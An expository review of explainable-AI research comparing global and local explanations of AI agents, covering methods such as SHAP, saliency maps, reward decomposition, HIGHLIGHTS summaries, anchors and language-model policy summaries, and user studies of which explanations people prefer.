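# Explaining an AI's overall behaviour or its individual actions: what users prefer, alone and in teams

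## Global and local explanations, and what it means to prefer one

Explainable AI is research on making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to the people who use or supervise them. Explanations can be global or local. A global explanation describes how a system behaves across many situations, and a local explanation gives the reason for one output or action. Researchers have compared the two by asking people which they prefer and by measuring which helps them more.

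Suppose a robot is searching a building for survivors after an earthquake. It has just left room 12, and its operator wants to know why. One answer is that the heat camera covered the whole floor of that room and registered no body heat. Another is the robot's general rule for choosing rooms, which is to go first to the one with the strongest heat or sound reading, and to the nearest one when readings are equal.

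The sentence about room 12 is a local explanation. The rule is a global one, because it describes the robot's policy. A policy is the written or learned rule that an agent (a system that acts step by step in some environment) uses to choose an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards, searching for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The learned policy is often a neural network that nobody can read, so a global explanation of it is a summary that leaves out a good deal.

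Huber, Weitz and colleagues point out in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* that each level also leaves out something the other supplies. A local explanation can show which information an agent used in one situation, but not how it behaves elsewhere. Examples of its actions in many situations convey its overall strategy, but not the reasons for any single choice. For example, an operator who has only the rule for ordering rooms cannot tell whether soot on the lens made room 12 look empty.

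*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines the distinction mathematically. It treats the AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and the explanation as a simpler model T that must have low error against f and low complexity over some region of inputs. For a global explanation, the region is every input that matters for the task. For a local explanation of a case x\*, it is the ball B<sub>r</sub>(x\*) = {x : d(x, x\*) ≤ r}, meaning every input x whose distance d from x\* is at most r. With a small r, the explanation might cover room 12 and rooms almost identical to it, while a larger r might extend it to every smoky room on the floor. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, call an explanation between local and global, covering a subgroup of cases, a "cohort" explanation.

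People easily apply a local explanation outside the region where it holds. *Talking Back* (2025) gives the example of a hiring panel that, when asked why it chose a candidate, might cite a PhD and a high publication rate on one occasion, and long industrial experience and large grant income on another. The two answers seem to conflict if read as general rules, but both can be true as local reasons. Sokol and Flach use "completeness" to mean how far an explanation generalises. One way to measure it is the share of all cases to which the explanation applies. If the reason for leaving room 12 holds for 30 of the building's 200 rooms, that share is 0.15.

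### What changes along with the level

When a study compares global and local explanations, the ones it shows people usually differ in other ways too. Suppose one group of operators gets a decision tree of the robot's whole policy (a branching chart of tests in which every path ends in an action), while another gets the sentence about room 12. If the second group is happier, the cause may be the explanation's level, its length, or its format, since most people find a sentence easier to read than a chart.

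A global explanation need not be longer than a local one, but amount of detail is the easiest of these to confuse with level, because a description of everything sounds as if it must be longer than a description of one thing.

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Global | "Strongest heat or sound reading first; nearest first in a tie." | A decision tree with 60 branches for combinations of heat, sound, smoke and battery charge |
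| Local | "The heat camera registered nobody in room 12." | Forty sensor readings from room 12, the weight of each, and the estimated value of every action the robot did not take |

The mathematical definitions above have separate terms for complexity and region, and reviews of the field also distinguish the two. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, treats parsimony, or conciseness, as a separate property. It covers both the size of an explanation and the complexity of its features, so a few high-level concepts count as more parsimonious than a very granular account. Sokol and Flach likewise list parsimony and complexity separately from scope, their word for level.

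An explanation's form is separate from its scope. The operator could receive the rule for ordering rooms as text, a tree, or a set of video clips of the robot at work. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles, describes an earlier scheme that treats scope and presentation format as different dimensions. The formats in that scheme are visual, verbal and analytic (numbers and data graphics). Sokol and Flach note, however, that the medium can limit what an explanation can express. A chart can show only a few dimensions, so a policy that depends on seven conditions at once may not fit in one picture.

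*The Forest for the Trees*, by Szőcs, Zhou and Wu, uses "global" for broad guidance from an AI and "local" for specific guidance. In navigation, for instance, broad guidance would be a series of subgoals (reach the river, then head for the mountains) and specific guidance would be turn-by-turn directions. Neither is an explanation, since a person can follow either without learning why the AI recommended it. Broad or specific advice can also come with either a global or a local explanation. For example, "search the east wing first" is broad advice, but "because three phones are still sending signals from there" is a local explanation, since it accounts for one recommendation. Findings about the level of advice therefore apply to explanations only by analogy.

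### Four measures of preference

The most direct way to find out which explanation people prefer is to have them choose. Researchers show the operator both the sentence about room 12 and the rule for ordering rooms, and ask which one the operator would rather have. This ranks the two explanations but doesn't show whether the operator finds either of them useful. It also matters whether people are choosing between explanations or between agents. Huber and colleagues asked participants which of two game-playing agents they would like to play on their behalf, to test whether people's trust matched the agents' real ability.

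More often, researchers ask for a rating of satisfaction or usefulness. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system or process. Their questionnaire includes statements that the explanation is satisfying, has sufficient detail, seems complete and is useful to the person's goals. They distinguish satisfaction from the "goodness" of an explanation, which independent researchers judge from a checklist without considering the user's situation. Most of the questionnaire's statements refer to an explanation of how the software, algorithm or tool works. That wording may favour global explanations. Someone who has read only why the robot left room 12 could give a low mark because the explanation did not cover how the robot works. If each group of participants rates only one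 type of explanation, no participant has compared the two.

Stated trust is a third measure. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argue that trust is an attitude, which calls for a questionnaire, while reliance is a behaviour, which researchers can observe. They show how the two get confused by describing two earlier experiments that both set out to measure trust. One measured reliance instead, by counting how often people accepted a machine's verdict on whether a hotel review was genuine. The other gave people a survey scale after they had worked with an algorithm for university admissions. A common measure of reliance is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the AI's, divided by the distance between the two estimates. If the operator expects a search to take 10 minutes, the robot estimates 20, and the operator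 settles on 15, the weight of advice is 0.5. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, also describes physiological measures. Whichever measure a study uses, the trust is in the AI, and a clear explanation of a bad robot should lower it, so higher trust is weak evidence that people prefer the explanation.

Finally, researchers can record which explanations people ask for unprompted. Hoffman and colleagues sort such questions by the understanding the person wants. They class "How does it work?" as a request for global understanding, and "What did it just do?" and "Why didn't it do z?" as requests to understand a particular decision. This method doesn't limit people to options the researcher chose, but what they ask for depends heavily on the moment. Hoffman and colleagues note that violated expectations are one trigger of curiosity, and Sokol and Flach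 remark that people mostly do not care about the reasoning behind an output they expected. Requests will therefore cluster around surprises, which are usually about one action, so an operator might never ask for the general rule but still be glad to have it.

### Preference and performance

An explanation could score best on all four measures without helping the search. Performance measures test directly whether it helps. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right, and speed is the time they take. A prediction test shows people new situations and asks what the AI will do in each. Hoffman and colleagues recommend also asking for a confidence rating and a justification, since a bare prediction can be a lucky guess. Overreliance means following an AI's recommendation when it is wrong. Measuring it requires cases in which the AI is wrong, because an operator who always obeys the robot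 will look faultless when the robot makes no mistakes.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) finds that studies with non-experts typically measure task performance, trust calibration (knowing when to trust the model and when not to), or self-reported understanding and trust. Of these, only self-reports measure opinion. The gap between opinion and performance is easiest to see with a placebic explanation, which is worded like a reason but carries no information, such as "the robot left room 12 because it had finished there". Because a person may well be satisfied with such an explanation, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) argues that satisfaction cannot replace a test of what people have understood.

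### Predicting a teammate, judging a recommendation

Prediction tests examine a person's mental model, the internal picture of how an AI works that the person uses to predict what it will do. Sokol and Flach distinguish a functional mental model, which is enough to operate a system, from a structural one, which includes how and why it works. The robot's operator might know that a flashing amber light means the robot will turn back soon (functional), or that it turns back once the remaining charge only just covers the way home (structural). People can overestimate how well they understand complex systems, so to assess someone's mental model, a researcher has to make them use it.

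A mental model is fairly stable. Situation awareness, a concept from research on pilots and other operators, is a person's grasp of what is going on right now. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military teams of people and AI systems, uses the standard definition by the engineer Mica Endsley, which has three levels:

- Level 1 is perceiving what is happening. The operator sees that the robot is in the corridor with 35% of its charge left.
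- Level 2 is understanding it. The operator knows that the robot is there because it picked up a sound from room 15.
- Level 3 is predicting what comes next. The operator expects it to search room 15 and then return to charge.

Researchers usually measure situation awareness by pausing a task and asking questions about it. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, apply the three levels to explanations, and *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) does the same for an AI teammate. The levels concern what a person knows, and they do not correspond exactly to global and local explanations. A local explanation mostly supports level 2, and a global one naturally supports level 3. But a local explanation can also support prediction if it includes what would have changed the outcome, for example that the robot would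 have skipped room 15 if it had less than 20% of its charge left.

Whether a person needs a global or a local explanation depends on their task. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) study a person who watches an agent and can take over from it for a fixed number of steps, with a penalty for doing so. A person who cannot predict the agent will either step in too rarely, which makes the team do worse, or incur the penalty when there was no need to step in. Explaining every situation as it arises may not be feasible, because the person would have to read the explanation and decide at once. Menkes and colleagues therefore favour a global explanation that the person studies beforehand. The National Academies committee takes a similar view of work under time pressure. It expects people to base decisions in the moment mainly on a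 live display of what the AI is doing, while explanations mainly improve the mental model they bring to the next occasion.

By contrast, someone who asks an AI adviser whether to take a fixed-rate mortgage can accept or refuse the recommendation without knowing what the adviser would recommend to other people. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a review of explanation methods for language-processing systems, argues that clients and customers need local explanations because they are concerned with decisions that affect them directly. This argument is based on people's roles and does not show which explanations they would choose. It also weakens over time, because a client who comes back every month has reason to learn where the adviser tends to go wrong, which is global knowledge. The robot's operator, in turn, still needs a local explanation when the robot does something odd.

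The earthquake search is a shared task because its outcome depends on decisions or actions of both people and AI systems. The mortgage is at most a marginal case, since the AI only recommends and the client alone acts. Shared tasks also vary in how many people and AI agents take part, in what roles and with what expertise. The smallest team is one operator with one robot. If a medic and a structural engineer join, the same robot has three audiences. The medic needs to know which rooms it has cleared and how reliably, and the engineer needs to know why it turned away from a staircase. In the National Academies report, team situation awareness means that every member has the awareness their own responsibilities require, and shared situation awareness means that members have the same picture of the things they need in common. With a second robot, a complete account of the first one's policy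 no longer covers the search, because somebody also has to know how the two robots divide the rooms.

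## How explanations of each level are made

A local explanation of why the robot left room 12 can start from what its sensors recorded or from the values it calculated for the alternatives. A global explanation has to cover many such situations, and a method can sample them, average them, describe them in words or compress them into a simpler model.

### Dividing one output among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to one output. Suppose the robot computes a priority score for every room, and f(x) is the score of a room with sensor readings x. In an additive attribution, the contributions add up to the score:

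f(x) = φ<sub>0</sub> + Σ φ<sub>i</sub>

Here φ<sub>0</sub> is a baseline, usually the average score of all rooms, and φ<sub>i</sub> is the contribution of input i. Lundberg and Lee, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), showed that six existing methods share this form and proposed SHAP, a way of computing the contributions. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, call SHAP by far the most widely used explanation method in science.

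SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It requires an estimate v(S) of what the score would be if only the inputs in some set S were known. To get one, the method keeps those inputs at their actual values, fills in the others with values from other rooms, and averages the resulting scores. The contribution of input i is then the average change in v when i joins the known inputs:

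φ<sub>i</sub> = (1/d) Σ<sub>S</sub> [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that lacks i, d is the number of inputs, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S.

In an invented example, a room's score depends on two inputs, heat and smoke. The average score is 5. Knowing only the heat reading raises it to 9, knowing only the smoke reading lowers it to 3, and knowing both gives 9. Heat adds 4 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its contribution is the mean of the two, 5. Smoke subtracts 2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its contribution is −1. Adding both contributions to the average gives this room's score, 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. The −1 is easy to misread, because smoke makes no difference to this room's score once the heat reading is known.

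The numbers also depend on how the method fills in the missing inputs. It can draw them from rooms that match this one on the known inputs, or ignore the known inputs and draw from all rooms. Ignoring them is easier and more common, but it can produce rooms that could not exist, such as one that is both on fire and freezing. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attribution that meets three reasonable requirements. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this result applies only once someone has defined v, and that the definition they choose affects the answer.

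For an agent that sees images, the usual attribution is a saliency map, which colours each pixel by its relevance to the output. Huber and colleagues describe three ways to make one. Gradient methods estimate how much a small change in a pixel would change the output. Occlusion methods cover part of the image and measure the effect. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the neural network from the output, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed into it. The pixels' relevances therefore add up to the output, f(x).

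In the game Pac-Man, a standard version of relevance propagation highlighted nearly every object on the screen. Huber and colleagues made a more selective version, which follows only the strongest contributor through most of the image-processing layers and highlights mainly the area around the player. They tested it by randomising the network one layer at a time, since a map that reflects what the network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. The maps changed, but too little when the randomised layers were the final ones, which turn the processed image into values for the actions. Such a map can therefore show which part of the screen mattered without showing why the agent went left rather than right.

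### Explaining an action by its value or its alternative

Many reinforcement learning agents estimate a Q-value for each action. Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Reward decomposition splits this number into its sources. If the robot earns reward for finding survivors and loses it for using charge and for being damaged, its Q-values might be (again invented):

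| Action | Survivors | Charge | Damage | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search room 15 | +9 | −2 | −1 | 6 |
| Search room 14 | +5 | −1 | 0 | 4 |

The robot chooses room 15 because the better chance of finding survivors outweighs the extra charge and risk. Q-values alone would show only that this choice scores higher, 6 rather than 4.

Decomposition is possible only if the reward has separate parts, and the agent usually has to learn a value for each part during training. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent of this kind that tilts mobile-phone antennas. Its reward weights signal coverage at 0.6 and signal quality at 0.4, so an operator can see which of the two a change in behaviour would worsen.

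The comparison of rooms 14 and 15 is also a contrastive explanation, meaning one that explains why the agent did one thing (the fact) rather than another (the foil). van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, construct a foil from the user's question. They add a bonus to the agent's learned values:

Q<sub>f</sub>(s, a) = Q<sub>t</sub>(s, a) + Q<sub>I</sub>(s, a)

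Q<sub>t</sub> is what the agent learned, and Q<sub>I</sub> favours the actions the user asked about just enough for them to be chosen. A simulation then runs both policies for a number of steps and translates the states they reach into terms a person would use, such as "in a trap" or "next to the forest". The explanation lists the consequences that occur under the agent's policy but not under the foil. If the operator asks why the robot did not stay in room 12, the answer might be that leaving let it reach room 15 before its charge ran low.

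The bonus is proportional to e<sup>−(d/σ)²</sup>, where d is the distance from the current state and σ sets how quickly the bonus fades. With a small σ the foil differs from the agent's policy by about one action, and with a large σ it is a different route through the building, so one method can explain either a single action or a longer course of behaviour. In both cases the consequences come from a model of the environment, and if that model is wrong about how fast the battery drains, the explanation will be wrong too.

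### Fitting a simpler model to the policy

The most direct way to make a global explanation is to train a readable model, such as a decision tree, to copy the agent. A tree fitted only to a record of the agent's actions will make small mistakes that lead to states the agent never visited, where the tree has no examples to copy. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, address this with an algorithm called DAgger. It repeatedly lets the tree act, records what the agent would do in the states the tree reaches, and adds these examples to the training data.

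A tree made this way also gives local explanations, because each action corresponds to one path from the root to a leaf. Zhang and colleagues use a simulated search and rescue task in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. When the engineer's policy is to explore the whole building before clearing anything, the path for one of its moves mostly tests whether rooms have been explored. When its policy is to clear rubble as it finds it, the path includes tests for rubble. However, if the tree is a poor copy of the policy, both the global explanation and every path taken from it may be wrong.

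In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) note that simplified models trade accuracy against readability, and Terra and colleagues measured this trade-off. Their method sorts each sensor reading into categories such as low, medium and high. It then groups the states in which the agent took a given action and lists the conditions those states share. The result is a long sentence like "I tilt up when interference is below medium and throughput is low, or when...". To test it, they convert the sentence back into rules and compare the rules' actions with the agent's. Using five categories per reading instead of two raised average agreement across three standard test environments and the antenna task from 74.7% to 80.2%, but it also lengthened the explanation from about 15 conditions to 20.

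Terra and colleagues also let the rules control the antennas in place of the agent. A set of rules that agreed with the agent on 70% of actions earned a reward of 10.88, close to the agent's 11.08. Another set agreed on 80% but earned only 10.10. Rules can therefore perform well without being the best description of how the agent acts, so agreement is a better measure than reward of how well they explain the agent.

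### Showing the decisions with the most at stake

A policy summary shows the agent at work in a chosen set of situations and leaves the viewer to find the pattern. Choosing at random would mostly produce routine moments, such as a self-driving car on an empty motorway. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Huber and colleagues describe in detail, instead chooses states in which a wrong action would be costly. It ranks states by importance:

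I(s) = max<sub>a</sub> Q(s, a) − min<sub>a</sub> Q(s, a)

A state's importance is the difference between the agent's estimated values for the best and worst available actions. The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and keeps a list of the k most important states so far. Once the list is full, a new state replaces the least important one only if it is more important. Each state becomes a short clip that includes the steps before and after it. In the original experiments, a summary had five clips of 40 steps each, taken from 50 simulated games, with a minimum gap between clips to prevent overlap.

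Suppose the rescue robot meets the following four states in order, and the summary has room for two. All the Q-values are invented.

| State | Go on | Wait | Turn back | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked staircase, east wing | −20 | 2 | 6 | 26 |
| Corridor, 15% charge, sound from room 15 | −12 | 1 | 7 | 19 |
| Cracked staircase, west wing | −19 | 3 | 6 | 25 |
| Room 12, soot on the lens | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

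The first two states fill the list. The west staircase then replaces the corridor, because its value of 25 is higher than the corridor's 19, and room 12 is never added. The operator sees the robot turn back from two staircases but learns nothing about how it manages its charge.

A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV reduces this repetition by comparing each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, rather than with the least important one. In the example, it compares the west staircase, which has an importance of 25, with the east staircase, which has 26, so it leaves out the west staircase and keeps the corridor.

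Neither version shows room 12, where the robot made the decision the operator wanted to understand. The robot's Q-values there are nearly equal because, with soot on its lens, it detects no sign of a survivor and does not predict that leaving will do much harm. If there is a survivor in the room, leaving may be the worst mistake of the search. Since importance depends on the agent's own estimates, the summary can miss dangers that the agent has not learned to recognise. Huber and colleagues added saliency maps to the clips to show what information the agent was using, but in most cases the maps did not significantly improve people's performance.

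### Averaging local explanations into a global ranking

Another common global explanation ranks inputs by importance. The usual method is to compute attributions for every case in a dataset, then rank the inputs from highest to lowest mean absolute attribution. This is the average size of an input's attributions, ignoring whether they are positive or negative.

Dropping the signs loses information. Suppose smoke contributes +3 to a room's score in half the rooms and −3 in the other half, while distance contributes −2 in every room. Perhaps smoke raises the score when there are sounds of people, who may be trapped, and lowers it when there are none.

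| Input | Contributions | Mean absolute value | Plain mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | +3 in half, −3 in half | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Distance | −2 always | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The standard ranking reasonably puts smoke first, but an operator who reads it could easily conclude that the robot avoids smoke, or that it seeks smoke out, and either conclusion would be wrong half the time. The plain mean makes smoke look irrelevant. The range (the highest contribution minus the lowest) shows that the effect of smoke varies, but it is zero for distance, even though distance contributes in every room.

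*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021), a study by a team mostly from Microsoft, found similar problems in real data. One model predicted whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year from 1994 US census records. Capital gains came third in the standard ranking, with a mean absolute attribution of 0.73, against 0.43 for hours worked per week. Yet capital gains were among the three most influential inputs for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours. Capital gains had a very large effect on the predictions for a few people, which pulled up the average. Capital losses came eighth in the standard ranking but second when inputs were ranked by range, also because of extreme cases.

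The team first interviewed ten machine learning developers and found that all ten used such rankings, although some knew that the averaging was questionable. In a second study, seven of them looked at the standard ranking and described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-expert and how they would start debugging it. They then answered again after seeing three more rankings, which ordered the inputs by range, by range without the extremes, and by how often each input was in the top three.

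With four rankings, the participants became less sure they understood the model. One said they no longer knew which ranking to trust. Five of the seven used disagreements between the rankings as leads, and one participant found a group of patients in a medical dataset with implausibly low blood pressure, probably a data error. Several worried that comparing rankings would take too long in practice. The study had only seven participants, who all saw the single ranking first, and it did not measure whether their understanding became more accurate. Still, a developer who had relied on the capital gains figure had good reason to become less confident.

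The local attributions themselves can also fail. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function of two inputs whose data points all lie on a ring. The output depends on the first input, but that input's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring, so its average is also zero. This can happen because SHAP fills in missing inputs with values that may fall outside the ring, where the function's behaviour can cancel out the input's effect on the ring. A developer who discarded the input because of its zero score would damage the model.

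They fix this by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values, which spreads the points over every combination of input values. They prove that if an input's SHAP value is zero across all those combinations, the function does not depend on that input there. The shuffled data will include some impossible rooms, but that is acceptable when deciding whether an input can be discarded. Shuffling does not help with the smoke example, because the local attributions there are correct and averaging them hides the pattern.

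### Rules that hold near one case

A local attribution does not show where else it applies. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) addresses this with rules that start from one case but specify when they apply. An anchor for the robot might be "If the heat reading is low and there is no sound, leave the room." When both conditions hold, the robot will almost always leave, whatever its other readings.

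An anchor's precision is how often the AI's output stays the same when the anchor's conditions hold, and its coverage is the share of all cases that meet those conditions. According to the documentation of Alibi, a software library that implements the method, the algorithm starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time until precision reaches a set minimum, for example 95%. If several rules reach the minimum, it chooses the one with the largest coverage.

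An anchor starts as a local explanation, because the algorithm builds the rule to explain one output, and a different input might produce a different rule. But the rule also covers many other cases, which makes it a cohort explanation in Sokol and Flach's terms. In a user study, Ribeiro and colleagues found that anchors helped people predict a model's output on new cases more precisely than linear attributions did, and with less effort. One would normally expect a global explanation to help with this kind of generalisation.

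The more cases an anchor covers, the closer it is to a global explanation. A rule with six conditions might apply only to room 12, while a rule with one condition might apply to half the building. Researchers have proposed combining anchors into global explanations, and a collection of them could cover most of what the robot does. But the collection may have gaps, and it may not include a rule for what the robot does when two anchors conflict. A study comparing "global" and "local" explanations could reasonably put anchors in either group, so its results depend on what the rules covered.

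### Describing a whole policy in language

Since 2025, researchers have also used large language models to write policy summaries. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) describes a system called SySLLM. It records an agent over many episodes, and a program turns each step into a sentence about what the agent saw and did. A language model then summarises the recurring patterns. If the record is too long for the model to read at once, the model summarises parts of it and then summarises those summaries. The system generates several candidate summaries and picks one at a moderate distance from their average, because summaries close to the average tend to be vague and those far from it tend to be too specific.

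Admoni and colleagues tested SySLLM with GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, on nine agents in simple grid worlds and a game similar to Minecraft. For eight of the agents, graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning watched two minutes of video and wrote their own summaries. On average, SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of the experts' points, and the experts confirmed 84% of SySLLM's points. Both figures give half credit for partial matches. All the experts rejected, for example, the claim that an agent frequently checked for walls in its path and nearby.

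Agreement with experts is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experts also saw only behaviour. One agent in the Minecraft-like game chose all its actions at random. SySLLM attributed the agent's repeated failures to "a lack of strategic adaptation and learning from past failures". This is true in a sense, but a reader would imagine an agent that tried and failed to learn, when it had no strategy at all. The experts gave this summary the highest precision of all, 0.93.

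The team also compared SySLLM with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a study of 192 people. After watching a longer video of the agent, 75.5% preferred the written summary. But participants given text and those given highlight clips did about equally well at matching a summary to one of three short videos. Both kinds of summary are global, so the study does not show whether people prefer global or local explanations.

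Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, warns that the more abstract and fluent a summary is, the harder it is to check whether it is faithful, meaning whether it reflects what actually drives the agent. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show how a plausible summary can be wrong. They gave GPT-4, also from 2023, situations in which the engineer's or medic's next step would be the same whether the agent was exploring first or dealing with rubble and victims as it found them. GPT-4 tended to assume the second strategy, which the task description would lead one to expect. When the agents were in fact exploring first, GPT-4 identified this in none of 20 explanations, ten for each agent, even with a record of the agent's behaviour. With the relevant path from the decision tree, it succeeded in 18 of 20. A stronger model might make better use of the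 record, but any model that falls back on what a sensible agent would do will be least reliable for agents that behave strangely, which most need explaining.

Readers do not reliably catch such errors. Zhang and colleagues asked 29 participants to mark false statements in the explanations, and found no significant relation between the statements they marked and the ones that were false. Some participants noticed that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy and still liked it at least as much as the alternative, because it could have been true of another agent.

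Researchers are trying several ways to make the text match the policy more closely. Terra and colleagues had three language models turn the data into text, but the models left out some of the information. The team now uses a fixed template for the explanation, and a language model only to translate the user's question into a database query. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang et al. (2026) train a language model to write explanations. They report that people and AI evaluators predict the agent's true decisions more accurately from these explanations than from those of competing methods. Admoni studies language models that explain their own decisions, and compares the inputs that drove a decision with those the explanation emphasises. Training can make the two match more closely without making the model worse at its task.

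Srivastava et al. (2026), in *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, put the explanation before the policy, the reverse of the usual order. A language model proposes a rule in words, the agent learns a new policy guided by that rule, and the two steps repeat. The agent's behaviour becomes easier to describe because the rule helped to shape it, although the rule may still not capture the whole policy.

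## What people say they prefer when one person works with one AI

Few studies have asked people directly whether they prefer global or local explanations. The answers lean slightly towards global explanations, but they depend on how the researchers asked.

### Explaining the strategy or the next move

In 2018, van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people a small grid in which an agent must travel from the bottom left corner to the top right while avoiding traps and a monster that moves towards it. Participants read pairs of explanations of the agent's behaviour and chose the one in each pair that better helped them understand it. Some explanations gave the expected consequences of the agent's next move, and others gave the expected consequences of its whole policy. The explanations also differed in whether they listed every consequence or only those that distinguished the agent's choice from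 the second-best one.

Afterwards, participants said which properties had guided their choices. The options were long or short explanations, ample or little information, actions or strategies, and near or distant consequences. They said they favoured explanations that addressed strategy and gave ample information, but the researchers did not report how often participants had actually picked the policy explanation from a pair.

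People can misjudge their own reasons for a preference. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as their main reason for wanting AI help with an email, but urgency did not predict which emails they wanted help with. They may have named urgency because a deadline sounds more professional than a wish to avoid effort, or because urgent emails are stressful and so come to mind easily. Participants in the grid study may likewise have named strategy and ample information because a careful person would want them.

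The grid was also very simple. As van der Waa and colleagues point out, the best next move was usually obvious, so an explanation of it may have seemed trivial. The rescue robot's departure from room 12, by contrast, puzzled its operator. The result is therefore most relevant to cases where people can already see why the agent took a particular step. It is also unclear whether participants liked the policy explanations because they described the policy or because they contained more information.

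### Broad and specific advice in a layered puzzle

Szőcs and colleagues controlled the amount of information much more tightly, in their 2025 study of broad (global) and specific (local) advice. Their puzzle is a row of eight squares, grouped into four pairs with a rectangle around each pair. Clicking a square switches it between two colours. A rectangle takes one colour if its two squares match and another if they differ. The score for a combination is

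score = 100 + s(Σ y<sub>i</sub>h<sub>i</sub> + Σ x<sub>j</sub>l<sub>j</sub>) + noise

Here x<sub>j</sub> is +1 or −1 depending on the colour of square j, and y<sub>i</sub> is +1 if the squares in rectangle i match and −1 if they differ. The weights h<sub>i</sub> and l<sub>j</sub> are hidden and change every round, and s is a scaling factor. The player has 20 tries per round to find a high-scoring combination.

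The global advisor recommended a colour for each of the four rectangles, which showed the player which pairs should match but not what colour any square should be. The local advisor recommended the exact colours of the squares in two pairs and left the other two pairs open. Either kind of advice cut the 256 possible combinations to 16, and the researchers selected puzzles in which the two kinds were about equally valuable. Both advisors estimated the weights from the player's tries, and the player could ignore their advice.

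After excluding four outliers, the researchers had 97 participants, 52 with the global advisor and 45 with the local one. Each participant played three rounds alone, six with advice and three more alone. Both groups did better with advice. When the researchers adjusted for starting scores, the global group did better than the local group in the rounds with advice (b = 3.043, p = .013, where b is the estimated difference in score). Scores fell in both groups when the advice ended, by amounts that did not differ significantly.

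The two groups followed the advice about equally often, but the global group benefited more from it. When participants followed a recommendation, they usually beat the average score of the 16 combinations that fitted it, and the global group's margin was about 4.9 points larger. A likely reason is that the global advice split the puzzle into four small choices. A player who knows that a pair should match has only two colourings left to try for that pair.

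However, the comparison is flawed because the local group had scored about 4.4 points higher before anyone received advice (p = .014), which the researchers attribute to sample variability. If that difference was due to chance, the local group's scores would tend to fall back towards the average in later rounds, and the global group would seem to have gained more from its advisor. The statistical adjustment may not remove this effect entirely. The researchers simulated the advice each participant would have received from the other advisor and found it equally valuable, which rules out better advice as the cause but doesn't rule out a difference between the groups.

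The evidence on preference is weaker still. The paper's introduction reports that participants rated the global advisor more useful, but its results do not compare the two groups' average ratings. They show that participants who scored higher rated their advisor more useful, and that this link was stronger in the global group (p = .022). No participant used both advisors, so nobody could choose between them. The local group also reported following the advice less, by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, although it actually followed the advice about as often as the global group did.

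The study concerns advice, not explanations, but it suggests that broad guidance works well when a person can easily fill in the details. Global explanations also require this step, since an operator who knows the robot's rule for choosing rooms still has to apply it to room 12. But the puzzle showed its upper layer as coloured rectangles, and Szőcs and colleagues note that real problems are seldom so clearly divided. They also suggest that the better level of advice may depend on expertise. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, experts planned the strategy themselves and left the tactical calculations to the machine. Novices may benefit more from broad advice while they are still building a mental model.

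### Studies with no clear winner

Other studies found little difference between the levels, though none of them asked people to choose. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested whether written text makes explanation charts easier to understand. They showed 128 people seven charts, once without text and once with text by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Four charts were local, such as a heatmap of the words in a biography that led a model to predict the person's job. Three were global, such as a ranking of the inputs to a credit risk model. For each chart, participants rated their agreement with "I understand how the model works" on a five-point scale, as well as their trust in the prediction.

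The text raised perceived understanding by 0.364 points for local charts and 0.323 for global ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .800). It raised trust by 0.256 and 0.255 points respectively. Truss and colleagues caution that they did not test for equivalence, so they have not shown that whether a chart is local or global makes no difference.

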